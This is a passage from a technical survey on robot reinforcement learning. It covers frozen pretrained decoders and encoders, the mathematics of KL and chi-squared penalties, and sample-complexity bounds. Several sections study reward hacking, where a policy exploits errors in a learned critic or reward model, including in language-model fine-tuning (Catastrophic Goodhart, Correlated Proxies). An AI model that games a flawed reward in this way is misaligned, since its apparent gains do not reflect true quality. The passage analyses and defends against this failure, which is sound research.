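| −1 | 0.04 nats | Lost the pretrained skills |

A fixed decoder corresponds to a KL penalty with an infinite coefficient. The racing result shows how much this can hurt performance when the recordings are slow or narrow, but the tasks were chosen for that weakness, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

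### The case for leaving the decoder alone

A changing decoder makes vectors harder to choose and also puts the replay buffer out of date. SPiRL's buffer stores the state, the vector z, the reward and the state H steps later. Once the decoder has changed, the stored reward and later state no longer reflect the effect of z. *Skill-Critic* reduces the problem by training only the policy that chooses skills for the first million steps in the mazes and the first 500,000 in the robot tasks.

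Zhang, Heo and colleagues (2024) keep the decoder fixed in *EXTRACT* and credit this and the KL penalties for stable training. Their method also improves the skills before freezing them. It groups recorded movements by how the camera image changes, usually into eight clusters. The policy chooses a cluster and then a vector of five numbers that adjusts the movement, so opening any drawer can be one skill with different settings. Each choice has its own prior and penalty.

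On the kitchen task, EXTRACT needed 300,000 steps to reach the performance that SPiRL reached after 3 million. EXTRACT also matched a method whose skills were designed by hand for that kitchen. Both EXTRACT and SPiRL fix their decoders, so the improvement must come from better skills or from making it easier to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues did not test EXTRACT with a decoder that keeps learning, so their explanation for its stability is plausible but untested.

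For LIBERO, the simulated manipulation benchmark, the researchers trained the whole model on 50 demonstrations of each target task before freezing the decoder, so these tasks were not wholly new to it. A developer with a few new demonstrations can likewise update the decoder before online training, then keep it fixed while the policy learns.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, found further evidence that the content of the fixed skills matters. They used a language model to help divide household demonstrations into skills, then froze the resulting low-level policy. KL penalties kept both the choice of skill and the decision to end it close to the pretrained distributions. On three tasks of about 200 steps, only versions of this method had any success, while methods that divided the demonstrations differently had none.

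Fu and colleagues' low-level policy also receives new observations while a skill is running, unlike the decoders in SPiRL and EXTRACT. If the can slips at the third of 10 actions, those decoders' remaining seven actions do not change. Pertsch and colleagues tried giving their decoder the state at the start of each skill, but learning on the new task became less stable. They suspect that the same z then meant different things in different states, which made the choice of skills harder to learn.

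### What a penalty on skills cannot repair

Because the policy and the prior use the same decoder, a penalty on vectors also limits how far the resulting movements can differ:

D_KL( π(ā|s) ‖ p(ā|s) ) ≤ D_KL( π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s) )

The left side of the inequality uses the distributions over decoded action sequences, and the right side uses those over vectors. The inequality limits how far the policy's movements can be from the prior's, but the prior's movements may be bad. If the decoder pushes too hard on a slippery table, both the policy and the prior push too hard, and the divergence between them can be zero. No value of β corrects this, because a smaller β gives the policy more freedom to choose among the decoder's movements but doesn't add new ones.

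The prior can assign high probability to vectors far from any recorded skill. Suppose the recordings contain two routes around an obstacle, which the encoder places at −1 and +1 in one dimension, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The normal distribution that best fits both has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01. Its density is highest at 0, where there are no recorded skills. Pertsch and colleagues found that more flexible priors gave no improvement on their tasks, so this problem may matter only when the recordings mix very different behaviour.

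*ASPiRe* addresses that case with a separate prior for each recorded task, such as navigation or avoiding obstacles. It penalises a weighted sum of the policy's divergences from these priors, with weights that depend on the state. Priors get more weight when the critic assigns high values to their skills, since an irrelevant prior can mislead the policy. But all the priors share one frozen decoder, so the available movements stay the same.

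### Fixed encoders and changed scenes

A policy that receives each camera image x through a fixed encoder φ has the form π(a|φ(x)). If φ maps images of a dented can and an intact one to the same vector, the policy assigns the same action probabilities to both, however long it is trained. A KL penalty will not reveal the problem if the reference policy uses the same encoder, because the reference policy also assigns the same probabilities to both images.

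Most of the recent evidence on frozen encoders comes from VLA models, which developers usually build by training a vision-language model to imitate robot demonstrations. The results therefore apply only indirectly to online reinforcement learning, and they conflict with each other.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted a range of vision-language models into robot policies, adding fewer than 1% new parameters. Freezing the vision encoder sharply reduced performance on the simulated benchmarks Calvin and SimplerEnv, while freezing the language part had less effect. The Calvin test uses a scene absent from the training data, so a trainable encoder helped even when the surroundings changed.

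The proposed explanation is that training on images and text does not teach the encoder enough of what robot control requires. Performance improved consistently when the encoder was first trained with information about actions, even if it was then frozen. A fixed encoder can therefore work well if its earlier training was suitable.

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) also reports worse results with a frozen encoder, using a score intended as a proxy for a robot policy's success. Of two versions of one VLA model, the one whose encoder was frozen during training scored 38% to 49% lower. This score is weaker evidence than a success rate, and the two versions had trained for different numbers of steps.

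*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on SimplerEnv. Its model, MiniVLA-OFT, has two vision encoders. DINOv2 supplies information about shape and depth, and SigLIP links images to text. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Frozen part | Familiar tasks | Changed visuals | New objects | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Both encoders | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 10.7 |
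| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 32.7 | 51.3 | 11.3 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 22.7 |

Freezing helped most with new objects and changed visuals. Freezing one encoder worked better than freezing both, which suggests that the model needed to adapt somewhat to the robot while preserving some of what it had learned in pretraining. Freezing the language layers reduced success to almost zero. On LIBERO, freezing both encoders raised success on familiar tasks from 83% to 92%, but every setting averaged below 5% on unfamiliar tasks, too low for a useful comparison.

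A likely reason for the conflict is that the encoders differ. DINOv2 captures information about shape and depth that is useful for grasping, and fine-tuning can damage it. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reduced DINOv2's detailed depth information to nearly uniform maps. An encoder trained mainly to answer questions about images may have less of this information to lose and may benefit more from fine-tuning. No experiment here isolates that difference, and the low success of Huang and colleagues' fully trained model could have other causes, such as the training settings.

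Results for one frozen encoder may not carry over to another robot model either. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) places different vision encoders in two VLA models, one with 450 million parameters and one with 3.3 billion, and trains only a thin connecting layer. The best encoder at one size was not reliably the best at the other.

A frozen model can also fail because newly added parts were frozen along with it. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) reports that another method, OpenVLA-OFT, did not work with a frozen backbone. OpenVLA-OFT adds inputs that start at zero and must learn to extract information for the robot, but freezing the backbone froze these inputs too. Such a failure doesn't show whether the pretrained features are good.

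The evidence on changes of viewpoint is weaker. EXTRACT's real-world furniture experiments used a fixed image encoder, and the camera positions, the robot and the objects' starting positions all differed from those in the recordings. The experiments didn't include a trainable encoder for comparison.

### How fine-tuning can damage a good encoder

Before these robot models, Ananya Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning a whole pretrained image network could give worse results on unfamiliar data than training only its last layer.

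For example, suppose an encoder outputs a feature of 1 when the gripper is above the can, in both daylight and lamplight. The last layer multiplies this feature by a weight, initially 1, to get the number of centimetres to lower the gripper. The correct distance is 2 cm in either light, but the new training data contains only daylight.

If training changes only the last layer, the weight becomes 2 and the answer is correct in both daylight and lamplight. If training changes both parts by small, equal steps, the weight and the daylight feature each rise to √2, about 1.41. Their product is 2, so this method also has zero error on the developer's daylight data. But the lamplight feature is still 1, so under the lamp the gripper descends only 1.41 cm instead of 2 cm.

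The example depends on an encoder that already responds the same way to both kinds of light. If the lamplight feature had been 0, the last layer would have output 0 whatever its weight, and the frozen encoder would have caused the failure. The developer would then need lamplit images and a trainable encoder.

Partial freezing is meant to work in both cases. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) keeps one encoder frozen, trains a second copy, and gives the policy both outputs. According to Huang and colleagues, this doubles memory and computation. Their method uses a single copy and limits how far its weights can move from their pretrained values, most tightly in the early vision layers. It improved results by up to 30%. A KL penalty instead limits changes in the policy's action probabilities and can leave the features inside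 the network free to change.

### Deciding whether to fix a part

Freezing a pretrained component causes poor generalisation when the component lacks something the new task needs. If the component already has what the task needs but the new data is too narrow to preserve it, freezing prevents that loss. Developers can often find out which case applies before a long training run.

Researchers can test a decoder by recording a few demonstrations of the new task, finding the vectors that most closely reproduce each stretch of actions, and replaying the decoded movements on the robot. If the replay fails where the original demonstration succeeded, the decoder probably needs new data or further training. If the replay succeeds but the policy still fails after practice, the problem is more likely to be the prior, the exploration or the choice of β.

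For an encoder, they can fit a small model that predicts the can's position from the frozen vectors, using labelled images from the old and new conditions. Large errors on fresh images from the new conditions suggest that the encoder has discarded the position or stored it in a form that is hard to use, so the encoder should be made trainable. If the errors are small, the vectors still contain the position in a usable form, and it is safer to keep the encoder fixed and train the layers after it, especially if most of the robot data comes from one room, camera angle or kind of light.

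## What the KL penalty does to a policy, and what it guarantees

When the critic's estimates are fixed, an exact formula gives the optimal policy under the KL penalty in each state. The formula shows how large a critic error the penalty can contain for a given β. Pinsker's inequality limits how much a component's average error can grow while the policy stays close to its reference. That limit depends on assumptions about the error and the states the policy visits, and some of these assumptions can fail in practice.

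### The best policy in a single state

Suppose the critic estimates the value of action a as Q(a). Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − β · Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. The derivative with respect to π(a), which is Q(a) − β · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β, must therefore be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

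π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( Q(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) · exp( Q(a)/β )

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π* into the objective shows that any other policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β · D_KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy weights each action by its reference probability times exp(Q/β), where Q is the critic's estimate. Because this estimate is exponentiated, a large overestimate can outweigh a tiny reference probability.

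Suppose a state offers three actions. The reference policy takes A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.099 and C with probability 0.001. The critic estimates their values as 1, 2 and 10. The estimates for A and B are correct, but C's true value is 0. Only about one recorded step in a thousand contains C, so the critic had little data to learn this from.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) | True expected value |
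|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 1.098 |
| β = 5 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.0075 | 1.11 |
| β = 2 | 0.780 | 0.142 | 0.078 | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| β = 1 | 0.097 | 0.029 | 0.874 | 5.67 | 0.16 |

At β = 5 the policy improves slightly on the reference. At β = 1 it takes C, the worthless action, 87% of the time. The change is abrupt because the ratio of C's probability to A's is exp(9/β)/900, which exceeds 1 once β falls below about 1.32.

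Any β below about 2.4 gives a policy worse than the reference. Even the best β, near 3.7, gives a policy that earns only 1.114, while always taking B would earn 2. If the critic's estimate for C had been correct, the policy would have earned 1.23 with β = 1 and almost 2 with β = 0.1. As in the earlier grasp example, a penalty strong enough to limit the effect of the critic's error also prevents most of the real improvement, which here would come from taking B.

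*Know Your Boundaries* (Goo and Niekum, 2022) shows this drawback by rewriting the part of the penalty that favors likely actions as a deduction of −β · ln π_ref(a) from each action's estimate. At β = 1, the deductions are 0.11 for A, 2.31 for B and 6.91 for C. B's deduction is larger than its entire value, even though the critic estimates that value correctly.

Goo and Niekum warn that a dominant KL penalty could therefore make a method behave like cloning. They propose deducting nothing for actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is above some threshold, and an infinite amount for actions below it. A threshold of 0.01 would exclude C and leave the policy free to take B every time. But it would exclude C even if C really were worth 10, and the method needs a model of the behaviour policy that is accurate about rare actions.

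The formula still holds over many steps, provided Q includes future penalties as well as future rewards. If the critic was pretrained without the penalty, its Q excludes those penalties, and the formula gives the best choice for the current step only. In language models, one can treat a complete answer as a single action and replace Q with the reward model's score.

### What a small divergence guarantees

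Let e(a) be the size of the critic's error on action a, and suppose it never exceeds B. The total variation between two policies, written TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the largest possible difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of actions. Switching from the reference policy to π can therefore raise the average error by at most B · TV. Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(D_KL/2), which gives

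E_π[e] ≤ E_ref[e] + B · √( D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) / 2 )

With a divergence of 0.02 nats, for example, the average error can rise by at most a tenth of B. Because of the square root, halving this limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least B, so the inequality gives no information. The policy at β = 1 has a divergence well above 2 nats. *ANCHOR* uses a bound of this order to justify keeping its policy near the pretrained one early in online training.

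The inequality limits only the increase in error. If the critic is wrong by 0.5 on ordinary grasps, its average error is still 0.5 under a policy identical to the reference. The component must therefore be accurate on the reference policy's actions, and data from another policy may not ensure that.

The error must also have a known limit, B. In the can task, every true value lies between 0 and 1, so a developer can clip the critic's output to that range and set B to 1. Without clipping, the output has no such limit, and a single estimate of 1,000 would make B about 1,000.

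The remaining assumption is that the two choices of action being compared are made in the same state, but a policy that chooses differently also ends up in different states.

### Small departures over many steps

Suppose the policy has a 1% chance in every state of taking an action that the reference takes once in 10,000 steps. The policy's chance of taking at least one such action in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 1% for the reference. Over the 400 steps the can task allows, the policy's chance is 98%. After such an action the state may be unfamiliar, and the critic can be wrong even about actions the reference would take.

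This policy's divergence is only about 0.036 nats in each state. To see what that amounts to over a whole attempt, write τ for the full sequence of states and actions. The probability of τ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the log-ratio and leave the chain rule:

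D_KL( P_π(τ) ‖ P_ref(τ) ) = E_π[ Σₜ D_KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ) ) ]

The divergence of a whole attempt is the expected sum of its per-step divergences, here about 3.6 nats over 100 steps. A developer who watches only the per-step average could easily miss this total.

Pinsker's inequality also applies to whole attempts. To guarantee that no outcome becomes more than 10 percentage points likelier than under the reference policy, the total KL divergence over an attempt must stay within 0.02 nats, or an average of 0.0002 nats per step in a 100-step task. A per-step divergence that is acceptable for a short task can therefore be too large for a long one.

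Similarly, the total variation between the two policies' occupancies is at most 1/(1 − γ) times their average total variation per state, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so policies that differ by 0.01 in each state could have occupancies that do not overlap at all. This is a worst case, and in many tasks an arm that makes an unusual movement soon returns to a familiar position, but limiting action probabilities alone does not guarantee this.

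If a developer can show that the occupancies are close, the guarantee extends to the states the policy visits. The average error over visited states and actions then rises by at most B times the total variation distance between the occupancies.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the error in a learned score has no limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper models the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an output and X is the error.

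A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−kx) for every positive k. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference distribution of scores is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

Their proof picks a threshold t and raises the probability that an output scores above t to c/t, where c is a constant. This raises the mean by at least about c, since a fraction c/t of outputs now score more than t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so a higher threshold achieves the same gain with less divergence.

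For example, let c be 10, and compare a heavy-tailed error that exceeds t with probability t⁻³ to a light-tailed error that exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. Whatever the threshold, the mean error rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and by 10 in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
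| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time, but its average score is much higher, and the entire increase is error. With a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average score.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where each step adds a token to the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer. If rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence from the reference. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's average quality is close to the reference's despite its high reward.

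The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training on a reward with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which may allow quality to rise too. The failure can't occur when the reward is bounded, so the theorem can't apply to a can-task critic whose estimates a developer has clipped to between 0 and 1.

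But clipping can cause its own problems. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, in every case except Starling on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

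They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a heavy tail further out is still possible.

Light tails alone are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. They expect independence to fail in practice, and suggest that this is why quality falls in overoptimisation experiments.

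One of their examples shows how much it matters that the error is independent of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for outputs whose quality is below −1 or above 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all outputs with an extremely high score are mediocre ones with a large error, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality back to zero.

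Kwa and colleagues argue that a fixed divergence target may be riskier than a fixed β. Once exploitation has begun, the policy can raise its score at the same divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme and its ordinary outputs worse. They base this on a simplified model with three adjustable quantities, and they describe the behaviour as likely but do not prove it.

### Penalising the squared probability ratio

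KL divergence is a loose guide to how far a component's error can grow, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. The chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the ratio:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π_ref(a) · ( π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1 )²

Its link to error takes one step. The average error under π equals the average of (π/π_ref) · e under the reference, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

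E_π[e] ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · E_ref[e²] )

This inequality uses a component's average squared error on data from the reference policy, which a developer can measure, and it does not involve a limit B. It is often much tighter than Pinsker's. In the three-action example, the critic's error is 10 on C and 0 elsewhere, so its average squared error under the reference policy is 0.1.

| β | Actual average error | Limit from KL | Limit from χ² |
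|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 8.74 | none below 10 | 8.74 |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, base χPO on this property. χPO is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model directly to human comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces DPO's implicit KL penalty with β · (½χ² + D_KL), which takes a one-line change to the training objective.

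If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can multiply an action's reference probability by as much as exp(R/β). Under χPO's penalty, the factor is at most on the order of 1 + R/β. With R = 10 and β = 1, the two expressions are about 22,000 and 11.

In the three-action example at β = 1, the policy trained with χPO's penalty gives C a probability of 0.008 and earns 1.14, while the policy trained with the KL penalty earns 0.16. The two penalties have different scales, so it is fairer to compare each at a favourable β. With the KL penalty the policy earns at most 1.114, whatever the β, while with χPO's penalty it earns 1.60 at β = 0.1. The example favours χ² because the whole error falls on one very rare action.

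Huang and colleagues give a case in which the data may not identify the right reward. One safe answer is worth 0.5, and the reference gives it half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of recorded comparisons. A fourth answer is worth 0. The probability that neither rare answer appears in the data doesn't shrink as n grows, and when neither appears, the fitted reward may favour the wrong one.

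With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL policy then gives the worthless rare answer about 60% of the time and earns 0.20, while χPO's policy gives it about 3% of the time and earns 0.47. A larger β would protect the KL policy from the error but also keep it near the reference, which gives worthless answers half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no β solves the problem for DPO in a more elaborate version of this case.

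The general guarantee for χPO uses the coverage of a policy, C = 1 + χ², which is the average of π/π_ref under π. With enough comparisons, χPO performs nearly as well as any policy with a low C, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The guarantee for DPO depends on the largest C among all the policies the model can represent.

The proof assumes that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy produced the compared answers, and that the language model can represent the best penalised policy. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on the coverage, which is unknown. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind when preferences are not based on a single underlying reward.

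A chi-squared penalty also changes the heavy-tail result. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a shift in policy can move the average of X by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of X under the reference. The t⁻³ tail has a finite standard deviation, so this bound is finite. In the table of thresholds, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would prevent it. If the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite, a chi-squared penalty can fail too.

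### Penalising where the policy goes

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) apply chi-squared divergence to occupancies, which directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar states. They call a reward a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

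The critic in the three-action example is a reasonable proxy by this definition, because its estimates correlate with the true values at about 0.64 under the reference policy. Yet at β = 1 the penalised policy loses most of the true value.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A short calculation shows why the correlation, r, matters. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder gives

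true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √χ²

where χ² now compares occupancies. With r = 0.9 the true reward is certain to rise if the proxy gain exceeds 0.48 · √χ². With r = 0.5 the gain must exceed 1.73 · √χ², so a weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty.

An occupancy penalty can treat two equally unusual actions differently. Suppose one movement leads straight back to the usual path and another sends the arm to a far corner of the bin for the rest of the attempt. An action-based penalty is the same for both when the policy chooses the action, but the occupancy penalty is much larger for the second.

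Laidlaw and colleagues compared occupancy penalties with action-based ones on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. Occupancy penalties gave more true reward in all four. In some settings, the researchers struggled to find any coefficient for the action-based penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed a meaningful improvement. Chi-squared penalties were generally less sensitive to the coefficient than KL penalties and often earned more reward.

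Nobody can compute an occupancy directly in a large problem, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and estimate the divergence from its output. This adds another learned component that can be wrong. Developers also don't know the correlation r unless they have some true rewards to compare with the proxy, so they may have to choose the penalty's strength by trial and error.

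Measuring KL divergence on occupancies would not be enough by itself either, because the heavy-tail result also applies to that version, as Kwa and colleagues point out.

### A critic that keeps learning under the penalty

The guarantee can also fail to cover a critic that is still learning, because the critic's error can grow even when the policy does not change. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021) argue in *BRAC+* that a policy close to the behaviour policy can have an arbitrarily different estimated value. *BRAC+* is an offline method, extending the work of Wu, Tucker and Nachum, that limits the KL divergence from the behaviour policy to the learned one's actions.

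An example confirms the claim if estimates are unbounded. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a rare action 1% of the time and the learned policy takes it 2% of the time. The divergence is 0.004 nats. If the critic values the common action at 0 and the rare one at M, the two policies' estimated values differ by 0.01 · M, which is 1 for M = 100 and 10,000 for M = 1,000,000. In the can task, the true values could differ by at most 0.01, so the rest of the difference must be error.

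The theorem in *BRAC+* is narrower than this claim. It assumes that every policy update can improve the policy according to the critic. It also assumes that every critic update raises the average estimate under the behaviour policy by more than Δ · √(D_KL/2), where Δ is the largest change in any estimate. Under these conditions, the estimated value of the current policy rises in every round.

The second condition already assumes that the estimates keep rising on the behaviour policy's own actions, so the theorem shows only that the penalty doesn't stop growth already under way. It doesn't prove divergence, because a sequence can rise in every round and still approach a finite limit. The proof also uses a form of Pinsker's inequality that requires all the estimates in a state to change in the same direction. If some rise and others fall, the safe constant is twice as large.

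The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained critics on six D4RL datasets while controlling the policy's divergence from the behaviour policy. The critics' average estimates still diverged on three of the six datasets, and performance eventually began to fall on most of the six. The researchers then penalised how steeply the critic's estimates change as the action changes, with more weight when the policy is further from the behaviour policy. This kept the estimates lower and improved performance in nearly all the comparisons. They ran each setting three times.

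A fully fixed critic avoids this failure, so the KL and χ² limits still apply to it as long as the policy stays in familiar states.

Zhang and colleagues also expect penalties on actions to fail when good behaviour is rare. If the data contains a few expert recordings among many poor ones, and the expert visits states that the poor recordings don't, the penalty makes the policy imitate the expert in those states. With so little data to imitate, the policy will soon drift off course. They suggest that a method would have to account for the distribution of states to recognise this and combine the better parts of the poor recordings instead.

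### How much data a penalised policy needs

The KL penalty also affects sample complexity, the number of recorded steps a method needs to find a good policy. Without a penalty, this number grows in proportion to 1/ε² as the permitted shortfall, ε, gets smaller. Several results from 2025 and 2026 improve this to 1/ε for the penalised objective.

The closed-form policy explains the improvement. A policy's shortfall is β · D_KL(π ‖ π*), which is roughly Var(e)/(2β) if the critic has a small error e. The variance of the error scales as 1/n with n samples, so the shortfall scales as 1/(βn), and reaching a shortfall of ε takes about 1/(βε) samples. Without the penalty, a small error can flip the choice between two actions. The shortfall is then proportional to the error, which scales as 1/√n, so reaching ε takes about 1/ε² samples. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is about 1,000 samples with the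 penalty and 10,000 without it, ignoring constants. At β = 0.01 the two counts are equal, so the advantage disappears once β is no larger than ε.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves the 1/ε rate for a penalty in the other direction, from the reference to the policy. The setting has one decision per attempt, such as one answer to one prompt. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate, and that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

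All these results need the data to cover the right behaviour. The usual condition, single-policy concentrability, requires that the best penalised policy visit no state-action pair more than C times as often as it appears in the data. In the three-action example with a correct critic and β = 1, C is about 2.3, because the best policy takes B 23% of the time and B makes up 9.9% of the data. The required number of samples grows in proportion to C. The condition applies only to the best policy, so on its own it doesn't protect a method that favours some other, poorly covered action.

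Many methods therefore add pessimism, subtracting a margin of uncertainty from estimates based on little data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate both with and without pessimism, for problems with a finite number of states and attempts of H steps. Without pessimism, the bound contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β). For H = 10, this factor is about 60,000 at β = 10 and far larger than any possible dataset at β = 1. With pessimism, the exponential disappears and a factor of H⁷ remains. Both bounds are upper limits, so the method without pessimism may need less data than its bound suggests.

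Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, finds both upper and lower limits for problems in which actions have partly random outcomes. With K pairs of states and actions, an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) and rewards between 0 and 1, every method needs at least on the order of

K · C · H³ / ( ε · max{ε, β} )

samples in some problems. A pessimistic method matches this, apart from logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4H. That is a very strong penalty. At γ = 0.99 it means a β of 140 or more, and the best policy can then at most double the reference probability of any action. For a smaller β the proven limit grows with H⁴, or with H³ once the dataset is large enough.

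Developers often collect data with the reference policy itself, and Liu shows that doing so provides part of the coverage needed for learning. If every action has a definite outcome, as when a language model adds a token, the best penalised policy makes no attempt more than exp(H/β) times as likely as the reference does. Huang and colleagues criticise this exponential ratio, but here it serves as a guarantee. The bound no longer holds when outcomes are random, because the policy can steer towards lucky outcomes that the reference rarely reaches. For that case Liu proves a weaker bound, which still lets a pessimistic method learn without a separate coverage assumption when β ≥ 1.4H.

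Even with the penalty, pessimism can still be necessary. Liu constructs problems in which a state has many rarely recorded actions and β is small. On these problems, a method that uses its estimates without pessimism can lose a constant fraction of the achievable reward, while the pessimistic method does not.

These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' criticism of KL penalties because the two groups of papers use different measures of success. The 1/ε results are about the shortfall in the penalised objective with β fixed, so staying near the reference is part of the goal. Huang and colleagues measure only true reward. Achieving a high true reward may require a small β, which makes the exponential factors very large.

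The 1/ε theorems for tabular problems also assume that a method estimates each state and action from its own samples. A neural network shares its parameters across all of them and can make errors that more data of the same kind won't correct, so the formulas are a poor guide to how many demonstrations a real robot needs. They are more useful for comparing choices, such as strengthening the penalty or collecting more examples of rare actions.

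## Choosing the policy to stay close to

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its reference, so a fault in the reference affects the policy. Developers usually choose among four kinds of reference.

| Reference | What it preserves | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the recorded behaviour | Every recorded way of acting, in proportion to its frequency | Recorded states and actions | Copies mistakes and irrelevant behaviour along with successes |
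| Advantage-filtered clone | Recorded actions that did at least as well as the current policy would | Recorded states and actions, rewards and a critic | A wrong critic removes the wrong actions |
| Policy from offline pretraining | Improvements that pretraining made on the recordings | A stored copy of that policy | May already favour overestimated actions |
| Moving reference, such as the latest checkpoint | Recent behaviour | A copy of the current policy | Loses its tie to the recordings |

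A reference that moves with each update does the least to keep the policy near its offline data. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) limits the average KL divergence from the policy before each update to the policy after it. Like TRPO's limit, this steadies learning but lets the policy drift. If the policy is a normal distribution with fixed variance, ten updates of 0.1 nats each in the same direction leave it 10 nats from the first reference, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means.

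A policy from offline pretraining may perform much better than the recordings, and a developer can check this by running it. But if the offline critic overestimated the value of the rim grasp, the pretrained policy already uses that grasp often, and a KL penalty toward that policy will do little to discourage it. If the same critic then stays fixed during practice, the value estimates and the reference policy will both contain its error.

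A behavior-cloned policy avoids that problem because cloning uses no critic. But it is still fixed, and it can be badly wrong in states missing from the offline data.

### Keeping only what worked

Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Keep Doing What Worked*, compared a plain clone with a filtered one. They fit the filtered clone by maximising

E[ Σₜ ln π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) · f( Rₜ − V(sₜ) ) ]

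V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate of what the current policy would earn from state sₜ. Rₜ is the reward over the next few recorded steps, plus the estimated value of the state where they end. The function f is 1 if the difference is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Setting f to 1 everywhere gives the plain clone.

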